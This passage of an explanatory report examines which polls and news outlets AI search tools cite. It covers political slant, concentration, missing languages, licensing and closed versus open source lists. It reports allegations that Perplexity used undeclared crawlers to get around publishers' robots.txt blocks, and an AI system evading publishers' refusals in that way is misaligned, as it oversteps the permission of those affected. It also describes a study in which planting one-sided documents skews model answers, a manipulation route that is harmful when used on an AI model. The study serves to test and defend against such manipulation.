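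Whether an outlet counts as centrist also depends on what the rater considers the centre and where the researcher sets the boundaries. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) set them at ±3.5, which made NBC News (−3.6) left-leaning and CBS News (+2.2) centrist. With boundaries at ±4, both would have been centrist. Rating coverage is also limited. *The Rise of AI Search* could match only about a fifth of the sites in its search results to an MBFC rating, though many of the others may not have been news sites.

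For a single country, audience scores from that country are probably the best starting point, with expert ratings as a check. If the two disagree about an outlet, someone should read the outlet's coverage.

### What twelve AI search models cited

The 9% of Yang's citations that went to news outlets amount to 32,865. They came from 12 search-connected models made by three providers:

| Provider | Share of news citations going to its top 20 outlets | News outlets cited | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | High quality |
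|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67.3% | 707 | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 31.9% | 881 | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 28.5% | 1,430 | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

Nearly all the remaining citations went to centrist outlets. Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations, and the Associated Press received 12.2%.

Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias, which is a bit strong for what the data can show about politics, since most of the users' questions weren't political. Google's top twenty includes Healthline and the film site Screen Rant, and one of OpenAI's left-leaning news sources is Know Your Meme, which explains internet jokes. Three foreign outlets (El País, Le Monde and RBC) account for more than a quarter of OpenAI's left-leaning share, and they are classified as left-leaning based on which Americans share them.

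The near-absence of right-leaning outlets is much harder to explain away. It holds for all three providers, and a large gap remained after Yang adjusted for question topic, the user's country and other factors. A model with these sources would draw its information about Republicans' views mainly from outlets that few Republicans share.

Yang looked at 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user picked a winner. Users tended to prefer longer answers, but their choices were not significantly related to the slant or quality of the cited outlets. A sample of that size could miss a small effect. Still, a company that tunes its product on user ratings probably wouldn't learn from those ratings that its sources had become lopsided.

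These models date from March to May 2025 and are several generations old. The newer audits described below cover concentration more than slant, so Yang's left-leaning percentages can't be taken to describe current products.

### What an unslanted mix would be

Minici and colleagues tested three models in May 2025, the same spring as Yang's tests, and their results seem to contradict his. Using MBFC ratings, they found that GPT-4o-Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave users more right-leaning sources than Google News did, while Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned modestly left.

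Most of the contradiction comes from the studies' different baselines. Yang measured from a fixed midpoint, while Minici and colleagues measured from Google News, which earlier audits had found to lean left. On a scale where 0 is the midpoint and negative numbers are left, a model at −1 would be left of the midpoint but right of Google News at −2. Both studies place Google's models to the left of OpenAI's.

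A curator therefore has to choose a baseline before calling a mix slanted. At least three baselines are reasonable, and the same mix can count as slanted left or right depending on which one is used. In an invented country, 35% of adults are on the left and 40% on the right, but left-leaning outlets get 45% of all news reading and right-leaning outlets get 15%. An AI system there gives 30% of its citations to left-leaning outlets and 5% to right-leaning ones, a left lead of 25 points.

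- Against *equal sides*, where the lead should be zero, the system is 25 points too far left.
- Against the *audience's balance*, where the left leads by 30, it is 5 points too far right.
- Against the *public's balance*, where the right leads by 5, it is 30 points too far left.

Giving both sides equal weight is easy to explain and suits a country with two parties of similar size. It works badly when one side of an issue has 90% support, and it gives no guidance on questions that cut across party lines, such as assisted dying. Matching the balance of what people read respects their choices, but it gives heavy readers more influence and gives none to people who avoid the news.

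The public's balance is the baseline that best fits the purpose of an opinion feed. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* (Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues) compared the sources of ChatGPT's answers to news questions in German-speaking countries with this kind of baseline. According to The Decoder, the outlets' average leaning was close to the national average, mostly between 3.89 and 3.98 on a seven-point scale. In Iceland, by contrast, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found that the outlets one AI service cited had audiences to the right of the population. Averages can match even when the spread differs, so the comparison should cover the whole distribution.

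For every group that polls show to be sizeable, the feed should include at least one outlet its members read. Exact proportions aren't worth pursuing, because an outlet's content doesn't simply mirror its readers' opinions. Quality also limits the choice of outlets. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* lists scores from an earlier study that gave Fox News 0.53 for journalistic quality, compared with 0.84 for NBC and 0.88 for CBS. A curator can include Fox as a source of the arguments its viewers hear and still take disputed facts from a news agency.

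Telling the model to find varied sources is a poor substitute. The Decoder reports that when the researchers asked ChatGPT's web version for a broad mix, it listed 1.9 times as many sites. The additions included more partisan and propaganda outlets, among them news-pravda.com, which has reported ties to the Russian government. ChatGPT also sometimes linked to sites that don't exist.

### Concentration

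A politically balanced feed can still depend on very few newsrooms. The British think tank IPPR put 100 news queries to four AI tools in October and November 2025 and analysed more than 2,500 links. The shares of answers below come from IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), and the shares of links from Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*:

| Tool | Most-cited news outlet | Share of the tool's news links | Share of answers citing it |
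|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Guardian | 27% | 58% |
| Gemini | Guardian | 37% | 53% |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 52.5% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 36% |

On average, a single outlet received 34% of a tool's news links. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC. ChatGPT cited the Telegraph in 4% of answers, GB News in 3%, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none, so a British reader would say its sources leaned left. Much of that lean would disappear on Yang's American scores, which put the Guardian in the centre.

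Google produced an AI Overview (the summary above its search results) for only 61 of the experiment's queries, so the 52.5% represents 32 answers and has a margin of error of about ±13 points. Another AI model wrote the queries, which also covered celebrities and sport. IPPR's headline, that ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC, is less dramatic than it sounds, because the BBC had no citations and any outlet with a single one would have ranked above it.

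The standard measure of concentration is the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index* (HHI). To calculate it, square each outlet's percentage share and add up the squares. The BBC's 41% of links in AI Overviews contributes 41² = 1,681. Suppose, for illustration, that three other outlets had 10%, 9% and 8%, and sixteen more had 2% each. Then

HHI = 1,681 + 100 + 81 + 64 + 16 × 4 = 1,990

The index would be 10,000 if all the links went to one outlet. Dividing 10,000 by the actual index gives the effective number of outlets, which here is about five. The tool cites twenty outlets, but its links are about as concentrated as if they were split equally among five.

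Some audits report the Gini index instead, which runs from 0 when every cited outlet has the same share towards 1 when one outlet has nearly everything. It can mislead because it doesn't reflect how many outlets there are. Minici and colleagues got 0.61 for both Google News and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Google News had returned 291 different sites and Claude 157. Adding rarely used outlets can even raise the Gini index, while the HHI, more sensibly, falls. If four outlets have 25 citations each and a curator adds four more with one citation each, the Gini index rises from 0 to 0.46 and the HHI falls from 2,500 to about 2,315.

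The media researcher Rasmus Kleis Nielsen calculated the HHI for IPPR's four tools from the shares of their ten most-cited brands. In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, he finds that the tools are far more concentrated than any of the ways British people reached online news in 2017, including going directly to news sites. He points out that the figures aren't directly comparable, because most of the 2017 figures track what people did over time, while the AI figures come from a hundred test prompts.

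A larger study reaches a similar conclusion with current data. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared the HHI of AI citations with the HHI of web traffic to the same news sites in each country. In the median country, citations were more concentrated than traffic by a factor of 1.23 for Grok, 1.35 for ChatGPT, 1.57 for AI Overviews, 1.60 for Copilot and 2.08 for Gemini. The systems' rankings of outlets were closer to each other (a correlation of 0.65) than to the traffic rankings (0.51), and the most-cited outlet was the most-visited one in only 21 of 76 countries. Part of the extra concentration may be unavoidable, because an AI answer can cite only a few sources. The prompts were in English and weighted towards the United States.

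A highly concentrated selection of outlets can still be representative. Carragher puts the BBC's share of British news traffic at 40% among sites with a known owner, and AI Overviews gave it 41% of news links, very close to its share of traffic. ChatGPT might look better on the HHI alone, because its top outlet had a much smaller share (27%), but it left out the country's most popular news source altogether.

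Shared ownership also increases concentration. Two outlets with 20% each add 800 to the HHI, but if one company owns both, they add 40² = 1,600. Carragher found that grouping sites by owner raised the traffic HHI by a factor of 1.3 in the median country. A curator who controls the feed can cap each owner's share. If no owner may supply more than 15% of the news documents, the HHI can't exceed 1,450 (six owners at 15% and one at 10%). A lower cap would force the curator to add outlets just to meet it, which would do more harm than good in a country with few good outlets.

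### Missing languages and missing regions

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* drew its 2,100 questions in February 2026 from six BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten sites the chatbots cited most were still mainly in English. English Wikipedia ranked first overall and also for questions in Hindi, where it received 3.1% of citations, compared with 2.2% for the Hindi news outlet Aaj Tak.

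That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because there is only one English Wikipedia, while many Hindi outlets share the rest. The accuracy figures are better evidence. The chatbots answered 79% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services, usually because they failed to find the right page. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) gives the example of a BBC Hindi article that put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant mariners. A chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have increased the bias towards English sources.

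The harm would be greater and less visible in an opinion feed. A reader can check a wrong figure about mariners, but English pages about India mostly address people who read English, and nothing in the pages indicates that the views in them come from a minority. A feed of English pages also leaves out a great many Hindi speakers, whereas the World Values Survey's Indian interviews left out people who don't speak Hindi.

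Adding sources in the local language brings a different problem in countries where the state controls much of the press. Carragher found that when users asked about a country in its own language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets were to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference. Users who ask in English can still get answers that cite such outlets. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, a company's account of its own benchmark, reports that about 15% of 12,542 chatbot answers cited a state-controlled foreign outlet, as did 35% of the answers on foreign policy. State media are good evidence of what a government wants people to think. The feed should label them as such evidence, and the model should never use them as a sign of what the public believes.

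A selection of outlets can leave out regions of a country. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) asked four AI companies' models about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search switched off. The models named an outlet as a source 761 times. Of these mentions, 238 were of the public broadcaster CBC, ten were of the Toronto Star and one was of the Montreal Gazette. The main newspapers of Calgary, Edmonton, Ottawa and Vancouver were almost absent. The test is weak evidence about models that use web search, and one model, Grok, supplied 95% of the mentions. The stories also came only from national outlets, which favours national names. Still, someone building a feed for Alberta should at least check that it contains something written there.

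Bridgman and Owen also tested the models with search switched on, using 140 recent articles. The models linked to a Canadian news site in 52% of answers but named a Canadian source in the text in only 28%. When the question mentioned the outlet and asked for citations, they named it in 74% (Grok) to 97% (Claude) of answers. An operator could therefore get much better attribution by instructing the model to name its sources.

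Paywalls made surprisingly little difference in that test. The models reproduced some of the distinctive reporting in 64% of answers about paywalled articles and 70% of those about free ones. When an article was paywalled, they usually found the same news free elsewhere. Columns and readers' letters mostly stay behind the paywall because other outlets have no reason to repeat them, which is a real loss for a feed about opinion.

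### Blocking and licensing

Publishers can ask crawlers to stay away through *robots.txt*, a small text file on their site, though compliance is voluntary. The BBC uses it to refuse the crawlers of several AI companies, so its absence from ChatGPT has little to do with the quality of its journalism.

When IPPR ran its test, a publisher could withdraw from Google's Gemini without affecting its place in Google's search results, but withdrawing from Google's AI Overviews would affect it. The BBC had no links in Gemini and 41% of news links in AI Overviews. The difference in opt-out rules is by far the most likely explanation, because the company, the publisher and the weeks were the same.

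Perplexity gave the BBC 31% of its news links even though the BBC blocks Perplexity's crawlers. Tobitt reports that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity said it respects robots.txt and had changed its agreements with outside crawling firms so that they would too. In the Stanford data from February 2026, Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers without any publicly known agreement, while GPT-5 did so in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. In their Stanford HAI summary, Suzgun and Zou suggest that Grok may crawl more aggressively.

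A company that respects publishers' wishes can end up with a less representative set of news than one that doesn't. A curator should still follow robots.txt, and can either pay for a licence or record in the feed that the country's largest outlet is missing and add others with a similar audience.

It is harder to establish whether a licence makes an AI system cite a publisher more. OpenAI (2025) announced a deal that brought Guardian journalism into ChatGPT, and by that autumn the Guardian was ChatGPT's most-cited news source in Britain. But the Guardian had an even larger share of the links in Google's Gemini, so the deal may not be the cause. The Guardian may be cited so often simply because it is prominent, free to read and in English.

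The German evidence is stronger. OpenAI licenses content from Axel Springer, which owns Welt and Bild. According to The Decoder, those two sites supplied about 13% of references in ChatGPT's web version but only 2% through the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model. Welt was the top source in the web version and 61st through the API. *The new gatekeepers*, a summary by the public relations agency Fink & Fuchs of another study, by the think tank Agora, says that ChatGPT cited Welt more often than the other nine outlets in its top ten combined, while Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and AI Overviews each cited a public broadcaster most. Welt's general prominence can't explain why only one company's product favours it so heavily. The licence is a plausible reason, although OpenAI hasn't explained the difference between its web version and its API, and the two may search differently.

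*OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports the most quotable figure, but also the weakest. It covers an analysis by Press Ranger, which distributes press releases, and OtterlyAI, which sells monitoring of AI search. In June 2026, pages from publishers with an OpenAI licence averaged 10.2 citations each on ChatGPT, compared with 6.9 for publishers without one. This is a correlation, both vendors have an interest in the subject, and they haven't published how they chose the unlicensed publishers for comparison. OpenAI has mostly licensed well-known English-language outlets, which ChatGPT might have cited more anyway. In the same data, publishers with a Google licence did slightly worse than others in AI Overviews, and Perplexity's licensees did about as well as other publishers on Perplexity.

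A better test would follow the same publishers before and after they sign licensing deals. If a publisher's share of citations rises from 4% to 7%, while the shares of similar unlicensed outlets rise from 4% to 5%, the licence probably accounts for about 2 points of the increase. Several deals could be studied this way. CNN agreed a multiyear deal with Google in October (Sicurella, 2026, *CNN signs AI partnership with Google to license its content*). British publishers were signing with Google over the summer (Ponsford, 2026, *The prisoner's dilemma*), and Brazil's Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial agreement (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*).

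Each of these contracts gives power to the companies that sign it, and could also change which outlets a feed contains without its curator doing anything. IPPR's *AI's got news for you* (2026) warns that the sources an AI tool uses can change overnight. A curator who relies on someone else's search index should therefore record each outlet's share of retrieved documents every week, and list any outlet with a large national audience that never appears.

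## A vetted collection or the open web

Besides choosing good polls and outlets, developers must decide whether the model may also use the rest of the web. With a *closed list*, it can use only approved sources, while *open search* lets it use anything the search engine finds. With a *preferred list*, the model may search anywhere, but its instructions or the ranking software favour certain sites.

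A closed list can contain either approved documents or approved sites. An archive of approved documents goes out of date unless someone adds to it. A list of approved sites stays current as long as the sites keep publishing, but the curator has to trust pages that nobody has read in advance.

| Design | Coverage | Freshness | Trust | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive of approved documents | Narrow | As of the last update | Someone has read every document | The curator |
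| Closed list of sites | Whatever those sites publish | Current | Someone has assessed every site, but not every page | The curator and the approved publishers |
| Preferred list | Almost anything | Current | Mixed | The curator, the model and the search company |
| Open search | Almost anything | Current | Depends on what ranks highly | The search company, and anyone who learns to rank highly |

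An operator can also block known bad sites and leave the search open otherwise. Such a blocklist lets in every site that nobody has assessed yet, all of which a closed list would keep out.

### An archive and a web search in Iceland

The University of Iceland runs Evrópuvefur, a website that answers the public's questions about the European Union. The state funds it but doesn't control its answers. In 2026 the service was preparing to relaunch with answers written by AI, ahead of a referendum set for 29 August on whether Iceland should resume talks on joining the EU. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* describes a test that its researchers ran before the launch.

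They compared two versions of the system, both using Google's Gemini models. One answered from an archive of about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013 and that had not been updated since. The other searched the web, with instructions to favour a long list of trusted sites. They did not test a closed list of live sites or a search without guidance.

The researchers used a Gemini model to write 287 questions from material that a fact-checking site had collected about the referendum. The largest group, 83 questions, covered the positions people take in the debate, the topic closest to what an opinion feed has to cover. Both versions answered every question. Five social science students with a background in EU affairs then completed 551 evaluations, covering 449 of the 574 answers. They marked each answer against seven yes-or-no criteria and could flag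 any source they thought unfit.

| | Archive | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations in which the answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewed answers with at least one flagged source | 6% (16 of 262) | 35% (65 of 187) |
| Reasons for the flags | 18 outdated | 87 untrustworthy, 23 irrelevant |
| Publishable with minor edits, among answers that addressed the question | 87% | 72% |

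The 6% and 35% figures aren't comparable, as the researchers themselves say. Reviewers could flag archive articles only as outdated and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant, so they couldn't mark an archive article as biased.

The 35% also depends on how many sources each answer cites. The 187 web answers cited 1,088 sources, an average of 5.8 each, and reviewers flagged about 10% of them. If every source had an independent 10% chance of being flagged, 46% of answers would contain at least one flagged source (1 − 0.9^5.8). The actual share is lower because the flags clustered in certain answers. A system that cited two sources per answer would score much better on this measure even if it chose its sources no more carefully.

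Most of the flags are also one person's opinion. Only 82 answers had more than one reviewer, and two reviewers each flagged a source on just six of those. The researchers acknowledge that people who specialise in EU affairs might lean towards the EU, and that this could affect which outlets they trust.

The archive's low score for addressing the question is less of a failure than it looks, because in 87% of the evaluations where it fell short, the model's answer was that the archive did not contain enough information. That is a respectable answer for a public service, and much better than a guess. But the gaps were worst for questions about positions in the debate, where an opinion feed would need the archive most. The archive left 59% of these questions unanswered because articles from 2013 predate the arguments people were making in 2026.

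When the archive covered a question, its answers were about as accurate as those from the web (89% versus 85%, a difference that could be chance), and reviewers would have published more of the archive's answers. Some of that advantage may come from the questions, because an archive from 2013 is more likely to cover settled matters, such as how the EU makes laws, which are easier to answer well.

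An obvious next step is to combine the two, with the system trying the archive first and searching the web only when the archive has nothing. The web would then handle 51.5% of the questions, and if 35% of those answers contained a source that a reviewer would flag, that would be 18% of all answers. Similarly, the researchers suggest letting the web search draw on the service's own articles. They had kept those off the trusted list for the test, and reviewers noticed several answers that cited a weaker page when a good Evrópuvefur article existed.

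### Bad sources in good answers

Web answers with a flagged source read about as well as the others. They addressed the question 90% of the time, compared with 93% for answers without a flag, and the differences in language, scope and invented facts were not statistically significant either. The 65 flagged answers were too few to reliably detect a gap of a few points. Still, an editor who checked only the text would have missed many of the flagged sources.

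Reviewers called far fewer of the flagged answers publishable (47%, compared with 81%). The researchers take this as a sign that an overall editorial judgement catches some of the problems with sources. That may give the overall judgement too much credit, because the reviewers had checked and flagged the sources in the same sitting.

Reviewers left 77 written comments on flagged web pages. They objected to a partisan outlet in 17, objected to an opinion piece in 16, and wanted the original document instead of someone's account of it in 15. These complaints are sensible when a page is used as evidence for a fact, but not all of them apply to an opinion feed. A column by a committed opponent of the EU is excellent evidence of what opponents of the EU argue, even though it is poor evidence about fisheries law. One reviewer recognised this, describing a page flagged elsewhere as "very appropriate"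 for a question about the public debate. An approved list for an opinion feed should therefore record the purpose for which each source is approved.

Approving whole sites is also too coarse. Vísir is a mainstream news portal that 61% of Icelanders with an opinion on the matter consider politically independent, yet it drew eight flags. Every flag for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece sent in by a member of the public, and Vísir publishes these pieces in a separate section. A curator could approve the newsroom's section as news and the contributed section as public statements.

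### How much a preferred list changes

In April 2026 the researchers tested the trusted list on its own by putting the 287 questions to the web-search version twice more, once with the list in its instructions and once without. Listed sites received 12% of 1,330 citations without the list and 21% of 1,183 with it. The odds that a citation went to a listed site roughly doubled, from 0.14 to 0.27, but about four in five citations still went to other sites.

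Some of those citations were permitted, because the instructions allowed other reputable sources where they added something the listed sites did not cover. Most of the listed sites belonged to governments, EU bodies and statistical offices, which publish little about ongoing debates. Even so, a curator who needs most citations to come from approved sites can't rely on asking the model to use them.

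An operator who runs the index can build the preference into the ranking instead. In the design by Lewis and colleagues, the probability of retrieving a passage rises exponentially with its score, so adding a bonus *b* to the score of every passage from a listed site multiplies the odds of retrieving a listed passage by e^*b*. If listed sites start with 12% of retrievals, a bonus of 0.67 raises them to 21%, as the instructions did for citations, and a bonus of 2 raises them to 50%. A very large bonus in effect turns an open search into a closed list. Operators who rent a commercial search tool usually can't adjust the ranking, but some tools let them enforce a closed list.

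Enforcing this list would have been a mistake. It didn't include RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. The only Icelandic newsrooms under its heading for reputable news were Grapevine and Iceland Monitor, which both publish in English. The same heading included the European Movement's Irish site, although a reviewer flagged a page from the European Movement as not neutral. The list was reasonable for its compilers' purpose, which was to gather authoritative sources of fact. But as a closed list for an opinion feed, it would have excluded nearly everything Icelanders read about the referendum in their own language.

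### The missing broadcaster and the rightward lean

The system never cited RÚV in the 287 web answers in the main test. The outlets it did cite had audiences 0.17 to the right of the population on the researchers' scale.

The researchers calculated this from a 2024 national survey of media use and political views. An outlet's score is the share of its audience on the right minus the share on the left, relative to the country as a whole, which is set at zero. The left-leaning Heimildin scores −0.41, for example, and the radio station Útvarp Saga, which opposes EU membership, scores +0.64. They then averaged these scores, counting each outlet once for every reference to it.

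Only 153 references went to outlets in the survey, and they covered nine outlets. The radio station Útvarp Saga received 30 of them. Recalculating without it gives 7.36/123, or 0.06, so that station accounts for about two thirds of the lean. The scores also describe an outlet's followers, not the content of the cited articles.

Neither finding appeared in the April test of the list. The cited outlets' audiences matched the population almost exactly (−0.01), with or without the list. RÚV received 50 citations both times, and Útvarp Saga 10. The April test used the same model, questions and search tool as the main test. The known differences are that the April test made the model return its citations in a fixed format, and that the runs were a few days apart.

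So it would be wrong to say that Gemini ignores RÚV or favours right-wing outlets in Iceland. The mix of sources apparently depends on details that most operators would never think to check. A curator who uses open search has to measure the mix in the exact product people will use, and measure it again after any change, however trivial it seems.

### What open search let in before the midterms

In the United States, campaigners on both sides run political websites that look like local newspapers. Researchers call these sites "pink slime". NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had counted at least 1,265 of them by 2024, according to Energy Daily, compared with 1,213 websites of real local newspapers. These are counts of sites, not readers, but the number of sites still matters for a chatbot that searches the web, because a search engine chooses among pages.

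On 25 September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in Politico of seven chatbots. They chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning partisan news sites and wrote election prompts that involved them. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

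NewsGuard built the prompts around sites it already knew about, so the 48.2% shouldn't be read as an estimate for election questions in general. Each chatbot gave 24 answers, so ChatGPT's rate of 70.8% is 17 answers and Grok's 29.2% is seven. That gap is probably real, but the samples are too small to rank the five chatbots between them with much confidence. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, a difference NewsGuard linked to the progressive networks publishing much more often.

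NewsGuard sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it profits from concern about this problem. That is more reason to doubt its choice of prompts than its counting, because anyone with the answers could check whether they cite a given site.

The US public radio network NPR found something similar a month later, using questions about competitive races for the House of Representatives. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that 19 of ChatGPT's responses, about half, cited a network of ten sites that each promote one Democratic candidate. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district care about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon presents itself as a source of reporting on southwest Michigan, but all 16 stories it had published were about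 McCann.

NPR couldn't find out who runs the network. The ten sites belong to a group of 37 that the security firm VisionHeight had identified and that mostly promotes Democrats. Republicans have such sites too. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* traced at least six to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, through disclosures on their Meta adverts. One Nation had spent between $198,900 and $274,640 promoting the sites, which have names such as Ohio Pulse and Peach State Post.

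Local races are easy targets because so few pages discuss them. Suppose a search draws five pages at random from everything relevant to a question. If 16 of the relevant pages come from a partisan site and 200 are ordinary ones, the chance of drawing at least one partisan page is 32%. With only 20 ordinary pages, it is 96%. Real rankings aren't random, but a site devoted to one candidate will match a question about that candidate very well. The Icelandic researchers cite work that attributes chatbots' use of Russian propaganda to a similar shortage of good pages on obscure subjects, and they expect small languages to have the same problem.

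Neither audit showed that the cited stories were false, and the Beacon may well have described McCann's policies correctly. But its readers don't learn that every story is about one candidate, and a model that treats the site as an ordinary news outlet will report a campaign's message as local coverage.

Open search can also let in plain falsehoods. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video had links to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims.

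A closed list would have kept out the Kalamazoo Beacon and Ohio Pulse, but probably not Wedgewood's invented polls, which reached the chatbots through aggregators that most curators would have approved.

### The case against closed lists

A closed list excludes honest outlets along with fake ones. It leaves out every outlet founded after it was drawn up. Small outlets are also easy to overlook, including many that serve a minority.

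Excluding unreliable outlets can also remove one side of a debate. Of the Icelandic outlets in the media survey, only Útvarp Saga and Fréttin.is have audiences that lean nationalist. Reviewers flagged pages from both, and Útvarp Saga drew more flags than any other outlet. A curator covering a referendum about the EU could have good reasons for dropping each heavily flagged outlet and still lose the ones that the most nationalist Icelanders follow.

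The Icelandic researchers also warn that a list of approved sources gives its keeper editorial power, which they find uncomfortable in a public body. This would be especially awkward in their own case because the government that proposed the referendum also funds the service. The service's formal independence would probably do little to reassure people who distrusted the list.

Defenders of closed lists can reply that the search company acts as an editor in open search, and that nobody outside the company can inspect its ranking. A published list is easier to criticize, since anyone who reads the Icelandic list can see that RÚV is missing. This is a good argument for publishing lists, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about exclusion. Open search still returns a low-ranked outlet to someone who asks about exactly what it covers, whereas an outlet left off a closed list never appears.

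A better way to avoid excluding small and new outlets is to admit sites by rules that a newcomer can meet. Requirements about age, traffic or prizes favour established outlets. Requirements to name the owner, correct mistakes and cover more than one politician are easy for an honest newsroom to meet. The Kalamazoo Beacon would fail at least the last of these. The ownership rule needs exceptions, since journalists under an authoritarian government may have good reasons to hide who they are.

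A curator can leave out an outlet without removing its audience from the polls, so the percentages still reflect that audience's views. But polls don't replace the arguments the outlet would have supplied, and they don't help on subjects that nobody has polled.

The Icelandic researchers prefer lighter measures, such as showing readers where the material comes from, having independent experts label sources, or letting users choose which sites the AI may use to answer a question. Labels seem the most promising for an opinion feed, though whoever issues them gains some of a list-maker's power. User choice suits such a feed poorly, because users who admit only sources they agree with will get a picture of public opinion skewed toward their own views.

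### Which design suits which material

The three designs can coexist in one feed, and the best choice differs by type of document.

A closed list suits polls because there are few pollsters, checking one takes days, and a single fake poll can distort a small average. Missing one genuine poll usually does less harm than admitting an invented one. The list has to apply to pollsters, not just to the sites that publish their figures, or an aggregator will bring in firms the curator never approved.

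For news, building a list of preferred outlets into the search ranking is usually better than using a closed list or a plain open search. The model can still find a small paper in Kalamazoo when the national outlets have nothing, and the software can label any site that nobody has assessed. An operator who can't change the ranking has to choose between a long closed list and an open search with regular checks. The closed list is safer for subjects that attract propagandists, and open search is better for subjects that change quickly or that large outlets ignore.

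The feed should be most open to public statements, because anyone may have something to say and a list of approved speakers would defeat the purpose. The curator's job here is to say where each statement comes from. The Beacon's stories could go into the feed labeled as pro-McCann material from an unknown publisher.

An archive of approved documents works for subjects that change slowly, when an institution answers in its own name and can accept saying that it doesn't know. It also needs an editor with the time to keep adding to it. A curator who can't promise regular additions should not use an archive for current opinion, and should show the date of every document in any archive that already exists.

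Small languages are the hardest case because they have few good web pages. An open search turns up weak ones, and a vetted collection may contain almost nothing. Searching the collection first and then the web is probably the best available option, as long as the system shows the user which of the two an answer came from.

Elections call for temporary restrictions. In the last two months of a campaign, a curator could stop the model from treating newly registered sites as news until someone has reviewed them. An honest new outlet might have to wait a week or two, so the curator needs enough staff to finish the reviews before people vote.

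## What the model does with a one-sided set of documents

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested whether models correct for documents that all come from one side, and found that they mostly don't. A curator's choice of polls, outlets and lists can therefore change the answers users get.

### True documents, slanted answers

The test used 210 questions on contested issues, such as whether it is wise to sell birth control without a prescription, with five questions on each of 42 topics. The collection held about 52,000 documents, including arguments for and against on each topic, and the researchers added documents that all took the same side. Two people checked a sample of 252 additions and concluded that the sources supported every verifiable claim.

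At the highest level, the additions made up an average of 18.9% of the documents arguing either side of a topic. That was seven documents per topic, or about 0.6% of the whole collection.

The search returned five documents per question, and the model had to answer from them in three to five sentences. A second model then recorded each answer's *stance*, which is whether it supports, opposes or is neutral on the proposition in question. A supporting answer counts as +1, a neutral one as 0 and an opposing one as −1. The *stance score* is the average over all *n* answers:

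*s* = (1/*n*) Σ *v*(answer)

The score equals the share of supporting answers minus the share of opposing ones. If 50% of answers support their propositions, 30% are neutral and 20% oppose, the score is +0.30. The score excludes refusals, because counting them as 0 would make a model that refuses everything look perfectly balanced.

Because the score is an average, it can detect a lean across many questions but can't show whether any single user got a fair account.

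| Added share of a topic's arguments | Score with supporting documents added | Score with opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

With no documents added, the score was +0.043. The smallest batch of supporting documents raised it by about 0.07, which could be chance. The largest supporting batch raised it by 0.33, and the largest opposing batch lowered it by 0.37. An answer that switches from opposing to supporting adds 2 to the total, so a rise of 0.33 means that at least 35 of the 210 answers changed.

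Those figures are for Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers also tested models from four other companies at the 18.9% level. With supporting documents added, their scores ranged from +0.318 (Gemma-4-31B) to +0.495 (Llama-4-Maverick). With opposing documents, they ranged from −0.095 (Gemma) to −0.424 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro). Gemma's −0.095 is barely distinguishable from zero, and nobody has explained why only the supporting documents clearly shifted its score.

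The search made the skew worse. The added documents made up 18.9% of the arguments, but on average they took 1.7 of the five places (35%) when they were supporting and 1.4 (28%) when they were opposing.

The instructions probably made the models easier to sway than a commercial assistant, because they required the models to use only the documents and barred them from refusing or calling the documents insufficient. A commercial assistant can search again or warn the user that its sources all agree. Most of the questions were also about what is right or wise, whereas an opinion feed has to support answers about what people think. A model could repeat one side's arguments and still report a poll correctly. The experiment shows that skewed sources can skew the answer, but not how far an answer about public opinion would shift if the feed also contained good polls.

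### Why accuracy checks miss it

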